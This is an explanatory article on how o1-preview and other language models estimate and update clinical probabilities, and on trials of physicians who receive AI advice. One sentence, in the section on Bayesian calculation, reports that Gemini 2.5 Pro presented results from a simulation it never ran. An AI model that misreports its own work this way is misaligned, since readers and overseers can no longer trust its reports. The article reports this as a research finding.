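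The spread in the clinicians' estimates is a problem for patients, because the answer depends on which clinician they see. But clinicians who disagree can correct one another. A doctor who thought the man with foul-smelling urine almost certainly had an infection might hear a lower estimate from a colleague. Asking o1-preview again would probably have produced another high number, since three quarters of its answers were 77% or higher.

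o1-preview's answers varied from run to run, which matters to anyone who asks it only once. The middle half of its probability estimates before a mammogram ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fivefold difference. Even 10,000 runs of the same five questions would show more precisely how o1-preview answers them but would not add patients.

### Had o1-preview seen the answers?

The *Science* team's check for contamination did not cover the probability questions, which were public well before o1-preview's training cutoff. Morgan and colleagues' 2021 article also included a table of the reference ranges, so the model could have seen both the questions and the answers during training.

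o1-preview's answers are evidence against simple memorization, because a model that had memorized the table would probably not answer 90% where the table gives 0% to 8.3%, or 70% where it gives 25% to 42%. Partial recall is harder to rule out, especially for breast cancer and ischemia, where its answers were close to the published figures.

The model could have come close without having seen the survey, though. Researchers have often studied how common breast cancer is and how well mammograms detect it, and a good estimate should draw on that knowledge. The stress test answers also varied, with the middle half between 6% and 13.5%, which fits a model working out the number anew in each run slightly better than one repeating a published range.

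Abdurahman and colleagues advise researchers to make sure test questions are not in a model's training data. They chose their moral values questionnaire partly because it came out in 2023 and GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have seen it word for word. Researchers could do the same here by inventing new patients, or by changing the old ones in ways that should change the answer. For example, they could make the woman having a mammogram 65 instead of 45, and work out the new reference range before asking the model. A model that relied on the 2021 article would tend to keep giving the old numbers.

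### Similar to GPT-4 or better?

In the preprint's discussion, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that o1-preview did less well on tasks requiring abstraction, such as probabilistic reasoning. They changed their conclusion from no improvement in the preprint to "modestly outperforming GPT-4 overall" in *Science*. The preprint's numbers support the later wording somewhat better, since o1-preview had the smaller error on 10 of 12 estimates. But outside the stress test and the urinary case, the two models' errors differed by at most about eight points.

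The *Science* abstract makes a claim about physicians "in all experiments", but some of the clinicians here were not physicians. Morgan and colleagues published separate medians for each group, which allow a rough check of the claim. o1-preview's median was closer to the midpoint than the attending physicians' on 10 of the 12 estimates, although on one of those the difference was only 0.1 points. Their medians were equal on the other two estimates, at 5% for ischemia before the stress test and 90% for infection after a positive culture. The residents' median was closer to the midpoint than the model's for infection after a positive culture, at 77.5%, and farther from it on the other 11 estimates.

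So the claim holds for this experiment as a whole, though not for every estimate in it, and it is about physicians who did badly. According to TechTarget, the researchers concluded that language models "have now eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". o1-preview did score so high on the Healer write-ups that a newer model could hardly do better, but this task is a poor example of that conclusion because nine of the model's 12 median probabilities were outside the reference range.

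## Did o1-preview change its estimates correctly after a test result?

o1-preview gave about the right weight to a positive stress test, but far too much to a positive chest X-ray or urine culture. The average errors cannot show this because they mix two mistakes, starting from the wrong pretest probability and changing it by the wrong amount.

Morgan and colleagues separated the two mistakes in their survey by calculating implied likelihood ratios:

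implied likelihood ratio = posttest odds ÷ pretest odds

This number is the weight the clinician gave the test, knowingly or not. If it is higher than the test's real likelihood ratio, the clinician overreacted to a positive result.

Brodeur and colleagues did not publish likelihood ratios for o1-preview, but its median estimates allow a rough calculation. The model's median estimate rose from 5% before the stress test (odds of 0.053) to 10.9% after a positive result (odds of 0.122). The odds increased by a factor of 2.3, which is within the range of 2.03 to 2.65 that the evidence supports.

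The table repeats this calculation for three of the four patients. For the clinicians' column, Morgan and colleagues calculated a ratio for each clinician and took the median. Each model's ratio is instead one group median divided by another, so small differences between the columns mean little. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, so for a negative result a smaller ratio means a stronger update.

| Test result | Evidence | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
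|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive stress test | 2.03–2.65 | 2.3 | 86 | 21 |
| Positive chest X-ray | 2.57 | 8 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Positive urine culture | 9 | 51 | 26 | 9 |
| Negative stress test | 0.51–0.56 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Negative chest X-ray | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Negative urine culture | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 and the clinicians after the positive stress test because they raised the odds of ischemia far too much. An exercise stress test is weak evidence, so a positive result should only slightly more than double the odds. The clinicians multiplied the odds by 21 and GPT-4 by 86. GPT-4's median estimate also rose after a negative result, from 2.5% to 5%, when it should have fallen.

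Rodman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why GPT-4 did worse after positive results. For three of the four patients, it gave the positive result several times the correct weight.

The table leaves out the fourth patient, the woman having a mammogram, because her numbers are too small and too rounded. A published median of 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%. With that much rounding, o1-preview's ratio for a negative mammogram could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.6, compared with an evidence range of 0.05 to 0.24. Its ratio for a positive mammogram would be about 8 to 12, a little below the evidence range of 13 to 33. The clinicians' median ratios were 44 for a positive mammogram and 1.0 for a negative one, which means a normal mammogram did not change the typical clinician's estimate.

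### High starting estimates

The clinicians appear to have updated their estimates more accurately than o1-preview after the X-ray and the urine culture. Morgan and colleagues warn that the clinicians' apparent accuracy on these two tests "could be artifactual", because people who start with a high estimate have little room to raise it.

A better starting estimate can make a clinician's update look much worse. Suppose she answers 95% after any positive X-ray, whatever she thought before. If she started at 80%, her implied likelihood ratio is 4.75, not far from the correct 2.57. If she started at 33.5%, the middle of the panel's range, the same answer gives a ratio of about 38.

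After the X-ray result, o1-preview and the clinicians gave almost the same probability, 94.9% and 95%, but o1-preview had started at 70% and the clinicians at 80%. If o1-preview had also started at 80%, its ratio would have been 4.7 instead of 8. The clinicians' apparent advantage on the X-ray therefore comes entirely from their worse starting estimate.

The clinicians' overall median ratio for the urine culture, 9.0, was exactly right, but it comb
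ines groups that missed in opposite directions. The median was too low for residents (5.1) and too high for attending physicians (16.9) and for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (27). The middle half of the attendings' ratios ran from 3 to 147. Some of the very high ratios arose because Morgan and colleagues changed answers of 100% to 99.9% to avoid dividing by zero. A clinician who went from 90% to 100% therefore got a ratio of 111.

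The clinicians' ratio for the culture is 16 if it is calculated by dividing their group medians, as in the models' columns. That is still much closer to the evidence than o1-preview's ratio of 51.

### The urinary case, step by step

o1-preview's largest error was its 90% after the positive urine culture, where the panel's range ended at 8.3%. Replacing one of the model's two mistakes at a time shows how much each contributed.

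With the model's own start and the panel's likelihood ratio:

15% → odds of 0.176 → 0.176 × 9 = 1.59 → 61%

With the panel's highest start and the model's own likelihood ratio:

1% → odds of 0.0101 → 0.0101 × 51 = 0.515 → 34%

Correcting only the update would have lowered o1-preview's answer from 90% to 61%, while correcting only the starting estimate would have lowered it to 34%, so the starting estimate was the larger error. In odds, o1-preview started about 17 times too high and then gave the culture nearly 6 times too much weight, which made its final odds about 99 times too high.

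This breakdown depends on the panel's doubtful ratio of 9. If a positive culture should not change the estimate at all, the estimate should have stayed at 15%, and the update would be the larger mistake. The update may have been reasonable if o1-preview was using the broader definition of infection.

For pneumonia, o1-preview's starting estimate was again a bigger problem than its update. A correct update from its starting estimate of 70% would have given 86%, still 21 points above the top of the range.

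### Mistakes that cancel out

o1-preview also gave all three negative results in the table too much weight, and the clinicians were closer to the evidence on each. Yet the model's final estimates after those results were more accurate than theirs.

Part of the reason is that its two mistakes pushed its estimate in opposite directions. It started too high on pneumonia, at 70%, and then lowered its estimate too far after the negative X-ray. A correct update would have given about 44%, but the model answered 28.5%, which was much closer to the panel's range of 10% to 19%. After a positive result, both mistakes push the estimate too high.

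A study that scored only the final estimate would miss this. It would also be a poor guide to the model's accuracy when only one of the mistakes is present. For example, if a hospital gave the model an accurate pretest probability from its own records, the model's overreaction to a negative test would make its final estimate too low.

### Script concordance tests

The likelihood ratios are based on four patients, so they could easily reflect chance. Liam McCoy, who also worked on the *Science* study, and his colleagues tested o1-preview's updates on many more questions in a 2025 script concordance benchmark. Each question already names the diagnosis or plan that the new information might affect, so the test mostly measures updating.

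Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in a woman with a swollen leg, then learns that she got off a 14-hour flight yesterday. Most experts would say a clot is now somewhat more likely. If the doctor instead learns that she is left-handed, the estimate should stay the same.

In the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview scored 58.5% on the 750 questions and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a long reasoning step, scored 63.6%. McCoy's team called this surprising because o1-preview usually did better on medical tests. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by o1-preview at 58.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. The models matched or beat medical students on several exams but did not do as well as senior residents or attending physicians.

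McCoy's team found that the models were overconfident, "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts", and that reasoning models overused the strongest answers. The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, reported that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. These findings fit the implied likelihood ratios, which show that o1-preview updated too strongly on five of the six results in the table.

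However, a script concordance score measures agreement with experts rather than with evidence. Under the usual scoring method, answers chosen by more members of an expert panel earn more credit. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark for emergency room cases, used the same format with a panel of only three emergency physicians, although the traditional method calls for a large panel.

Experts can share the same mistake. If a question asked how a positive stress test should change the likelihood of ischemia, a panel like the clinicians in Morgan's survey would probably choose the strongest increase, and a model that correctly chose a small increase would lose points for disagreeing with them. The benchmark therefore cannot show that o1-preview updates less accurately than physicians, though it adds to the evidence that the model's updates are often too strong.

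### The pull of an earlier estimate

The *Science* study had o1-preview revise each estimate only once. In a hospital, results arrive over hours or days, and a model may be given its earlier estimate each time. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested this with the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. Eight freely available models estimated the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, with and without being given their previous estimate.

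Seeing the test result made the new estimate less accurate more often than it helped. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, the error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. The average error increased for all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

Zeng and Zhang then changed only the earlier estimate and kept the patient's current data the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. Some influence is not in itself a mistake, because Bayes' rule (the rule for updating odds with a likelihood ratio) also gives a higher answer when the starting estimate is higher. But the researchers had chosen the earlier estimates themselves, so those estimates contained no information about the patient.

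The researchers also changed the patient's breathing measurements while keeping the earlier estimate fixed. A strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while a strong improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of such a gap can come from the starting estimate, since a risk of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. After the researchers adjusted for this, moderate and strong worsening still had more effect than moderate and strong improvement. But worsening and improvement may not be equally informative, so a perfect forecaster might also respond to them unequally.

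o1-preview overreacted more to bad news on two of its tests. A positive X-ray had about three times the weight it should have had, and a negative one about twice. For the urine culture, the figures were nearly six times and about twice. The stress test did not follow this pattern.

Zeng and Zhang's models were small by current standards, and their forecasts were poor. Qwen3-8B correctly ranked a patient who would need a ventilator above one who would not about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Relying on an earlier number may make more sense when a model can hardly tell which patients are at risk, so larger models may behave differently. Still, telling the models to consider the evidence first, or not to anchor on the earlier estimate, did not solve the anchoring problem.

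### Can reasoning models do the calculation?

When the GPT-4 results came out in 2023, Rodman said that such models do not calculate probabilities the way epidemiologists do, by looking up how common the disease is and how accurate the test is, then applying Bayes' rule. In their article, Rodman and colleagues suggested that the range of GPT-4's answers to the patient cases came from randomness in generating text. The exception was the abstract question, which supplied the numbers.

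Current reasoning models can update probabilities well when they have the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on identifying an invented protein from a series of experiments. The models received the starting probabilities and a full description of how each protein behaves in each experiment, and the researchers compared their answers with the exact ones.

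Without a reasoning step, the five models tested were far off after only a few experiments. The three models that had a reasoning mode came very close to the exact answers when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. On a harder version that needs a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized the problem but reported results from a simulation it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the correct method.

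Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models' probabilities fit together when each question came in a separate conversation. The example of 100 patients near the start shows the idea. If a model puts the chance of a disease at 20%, the chance of a positive test at 80% for people with it and 20% for people without it, then it should put the overall chance of a positive test at 32%:

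0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32

Potash's questions were not medical but had the same structure. For example, a model had to work out from an inspection log which of three faults a machine had. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Their direct answers differed from the ones their other answers implied by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. All seven models were nearly exact on the simpler problems that supplied every number.

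The gaps grew when the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims. For a probability near 50%, the average gap on those questions was equivalent to about 15 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. Models that reasoned longer were not necessarily more consistent. The two best models generated 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones generated 4,400 to 7,200.

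So Rodman's remark no longer holds for reasoning models that have all the numbers. Whether it holds for o1-preview on the four patients is less clear, because those questions did not include the accuracy of the tests. If o1-preview had recalled the published figures and calculated correctly, its implied ratios should have matched the evidence for every test, but only the ratio for the positive stress test did.

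o1-preview may still have calculated its answer, but from the wrong inputs. If it used a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% for a urine culture, the likelihood ratio would be 47.5. That would correctly raise a probability of 15% to 89%, almost exactly o1-preview's answer. We can't tell from the implied ratio whether it did this or didn't calculate at all.

Researchers could tell these apart by asking for the inputs as well. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models learned that a man and a woman at a hospital were a doctor and a nurse, but not which was which. They estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after receiving new information. They also estimated the likelihoods needed for Bayes' rule, so the researchers could use each model's own numbers to calculate what its second estimate should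 have been. For the urinary case, researchers could ask o1-preview for the sensitivity and specificity of a urine culture, before or after it gave its probabilities.

### Choosing the starting number

o1-preview's larger problem on pneumonia and, by the panel's figures, on the urinary case was a wrong pretest probability, which better arithmetic cannot fix. Morgan and colleagues likewise attribute the clinicians' errors mostly to their starting estimates. They point out that doctors have pretest calculators for few diseases. Cardiac ischemia is one of them, which may be why clinicians' starting estimates were better for that case than for the others.

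Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested the starting estimates of two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, using data from 660 real hospital patients. The models estimated how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, based on vital signs and laboratory results. Physicians had already determined the true diagnoses from the patients' charts.

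Gao and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Among patients given a 20% chance of sepsis, for example, about 20% should have it. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, and Llama3-70B's stated probabilities for it missed the actual rates by an average of 77 percentage points. An ordinary statistical program trained on the same kind of data was off by 10 points.

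When the researchers added each patient's sex to the description, Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 77 points to 1. This doesn't show that the model had become good at diagnosis, because a program that answered 11% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated for heart failure in this group but useless for deciding who has it. Overall, the models' stated probabilities were about as good as guessing at separating patients who had a disease from those who didn't.

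These models are much weaker than o1-preview, and weaker still than the models available in late 2026, so the size of their errors is little evidence of how current systems perform. The study's design is more useful than its numbers, because researchers could use records like Gao's to check a model's starting estimates against real diagnoses. The *Science* team could not measure calibration with four invented patients. If researchers also recorded the model's estimates before and after each test, they could check its updates on the same patients.

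## What happens when doctors are shown a model's reasoning or probabilities?

o1-preview worked alone in both tasks. A more accurate probability helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does, and no doctor read the model's write-ups or probabilities before deciding how to treat a patient. Its scores therefore cannot show whether its output would improve care.

### When a probability changes treatment

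The treatment threshold is the probability above which treating a patient does more good than harm on average:

treatment threshold = harm of unnecessary treatment ÷ (harm of unnecessary treatment + benefit of needed treatment)

Suppose a doctor thinks treatment helps a patient with cardiac ischemia four times as much as it harms a patient without ischemia. Her threshold for treating is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Her patient is the woman with chest pain from the survey, whose stress test was positive. If the doctor puts the chance of ischemia at 11%, as o1-preview did, she will hold off on heart medicines and look for another cause, such as acid reflux, or order a more accurate test. If she puts it at 70%, as the typical clinician did, she will start the medicines. She may also send the woman for an angiogram, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart, with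 a small risk of bleeding or stroke.

The threshold depends on the disease, the treatment, and how much risk the doctor and patient will accept, according to AHRQ, a US government agency for health research. Nixon and colleagues inferred that clinicians consider a missed case of heart disease about 21 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A doctor who shares that view has a threshold of about 4.5%, so lowering the estimate for the woman with chest pain from 70% to 11% would not change the doctor's decision to treat her.

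### Do doctors believe the number?

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested how much primary care physicians in Denmark trust an AI prediction. The 372 physicians read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. Some then saw the result of a urine dipstick, a test they use all the time, while others saw an AI tool's prediction, and both groups answered again. The researchers made the two equally accurate.

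The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick result, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI. The tool was a hypothetical statistical program trained on patient records rather than a language model, and it gave a positive or negative result instead of a percentage. Doctors might therefore react differently to a number from a chatbot.

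A negative dipstick is more informative than a positive one. The version in the experiment has a published sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 58%, which give likelihood ratios of about 1.9 for a positive result and 0.33 for a negative one. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They gave the AI's positive predictions about the right weight and its negative ones too little, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

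Huang and colleagues also showed some physicians both results and told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. These physicians still changed their estimates almost as much as if the two results had been independent, in effect counting the dipstick twice.

Software could update a doctor's probabilities for them. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, will test this on eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Clinicians first give their own probability for each of five diagnoses. In one version, the software multiplies their odds by a likelihood ratio from the AI and displays the change in probability, for example from 45% to 72%. In the other, they see the AI's own probability and the three findings that most affected it. Each version is shown with or without a 95% confidence interval,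 and half of each clinician's cases have deliberately misleading predictions.

The change from 45% to 72% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. This kind of display can correct a bad update, but it still relies on the clinician's starting estimate, and starting estimates were the bigger problem in Morgan's survey. If a clinician started at 80% for pneumonia, even a display using the panel's likelihood ratio would show her 91% after a positive X-ray, well above the top of the panel's range, 65%. Seeing the AI's probability might at least alert her that she had started too high.

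The confidence intervals may also look more useful in the trial than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers will make them 1.5 times wider when a prediction is misleading. Clinicians could take the extra width as a hint, but a real model's intervals might not be wider when its predictions are wrong.

The trial was due to run from February to December 2026 with about 100 participants. The Tundra Space directory's copy of the registry entry, *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, still listed it as not yet recruiting at the last update on 9 March 2026.

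### Which explanations help?

The trial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. Philipp Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of these formats or to no AI. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
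|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because it made radiologists better able to spot GPT-4's errors, but the last column only partly supports that explanation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a ranked list, but about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

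GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, so some of the doctors' gain came from better advice. The gain was still significant after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's errors. It disappeared when the team kept only the cases that GPT-4 got either right or wrong in every format, though that left out the cases where the advice differed most.

Radiologists did worst with the ranked list when GPT-4 was wrong, and that format is the closest to o1-preview's Healer write-ups. The team suspects that a list of five diseases looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in this format and only four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of the extra wrong answers may have been more convincing.

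Errors in the explanation made little difference to whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. When the step-by-step format gave the right diagnosis, they followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not. They may have recognized the right diagnosis without the explanation. Still, a note with a perfect R-IDEA score can contain errors, and it would be unwise to count on readers to catch them.

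A reader can check an explanation more easily if it cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

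The physicians also judged whether the passages supported the model's answer. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 decisions if a passage seemed to support it, and in 17 of 50 if none did. Apparent support also swayed physicians when the model was wrong. Those who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 decisions if a passage seemed to support the model's, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

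These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive passages at random. Wrong answers with convincing sources may have come up mostly on hard questions, where the physicians were less sure. The study also had no group that answered twice without help, so a second look at the question may explain some of the overall gain.

### How much harm does wrong advice do?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Researchers gave them six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases.

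Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed-advice group's average includes the three cases in which the advice had no errors. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

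In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less harm among 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public lost 21 points of accuracy when wrong advice came with a written explanation from a language model. Xu, the lead author, said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while other people may treat it as part of the evidence.

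More simply, the physicians lost so little accuracy because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. The doctors in Pakistan started with much higher accuracy, so it could fall much further.

Written explanations also helped these physicians least. Their accuracy rose by about 18 points with an explanation from a language model and by about 26 points with only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, although the difference was not statistically significant. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly found that correct explanations gave 111 medical students no significant benefit over no explanation, while misleading ones made their diagnoses worse.

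Researchers disagree about when doctors should see the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before making their own, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped only if they came before doctors had formed their own ideas. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in Xu's experiment, so waiting may protect a doctor's independent judgment with little loss of accuracy.

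Another option is to show doctors a model's reasoning traces, the text it generates before it answers. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), set in a primary care clinic, the confidence expressed in a model's traces was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. The researchers inferred from this that merely giving physicians the traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. Spitzer's results suggest that reasoning written for a reader can be more useful.

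### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

Much of this research followed a surprising result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, or conventional resources alone. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, the same unpublished vignettes that the *Science* team later gave o1-preview.

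Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with only conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of this gap. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while more than half of the physicians had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. As on R-IDEA, the scoring may also have favored longer answers, because it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis.

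Later trials, including Goh's 2025 trial on the management cases, have been more encouraging. According to a summary in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the gains may be larger when doctors have training or when the AI is part of a planned workflow.

The *Science* article includes earlier scores from physicians who could use GPT-4. Their median on the five management cases was 41%, almost the same as the 42% GPT-4 scored alone, while o1-preview scored 89%. Brodeur and colleagues did not test physicians who could consult o1-preview, so we don't know how much closer to its score they would have come.

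### Real patient notes

Written cases make it easy to plant errors and count how many doctors follow them, but doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial, in real clinics, of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. To check whether physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a program could distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. The program did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

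The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show that physicians caught its mistakes. Their notes would have stayed the same whether they ignored the assessments or read and agreed with them. To find out whether physicians catch errors, researchers would have to identify the wrong assessments and check what each physician wrote afterward.

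### What should a trial measure?

Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which enroll patients and track their outcomes. They want hospitals to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy, and they urge health systems to start investing in the computing and design that AI tools need. They argue that wider use of these tools could reduce the harm from wrong and late diagnoses.

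Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia are more cautious in *AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?*, a commentary on this research in *Science*. According to Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), they want these systems to be carefully evaluated before hospitals adopt them widely, and success to be measured by better outcomes for patients. They warn that algorithms trained on unrepresentative data can make care less fair. Cornelisse compares AI to doctors, who may not practice without supervision and evaluation.

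The two teams agree on the need for trials, but the evidence that Hopkins and Cornelisse want is harder to collect. Most of the experiments above measured answers to written cases, not patients' health. Few could provide much evidence about fairness either. In Xu's experiment, the gap in physicians' accuracy between cases with light and dark skin was 4.6 points without AI and 2.9 with it, but neither gap was statistically significant, even with 153 physicians.

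Rodman told Narang that the *Science* results do not mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". He thinks the most obvious use is as a second check that flags when a doctor may be making a mistake. A trial of that use would need to count false alarms as well as prevented errors, since a doctor may abandon a correct diagnosis because of a false alarm.
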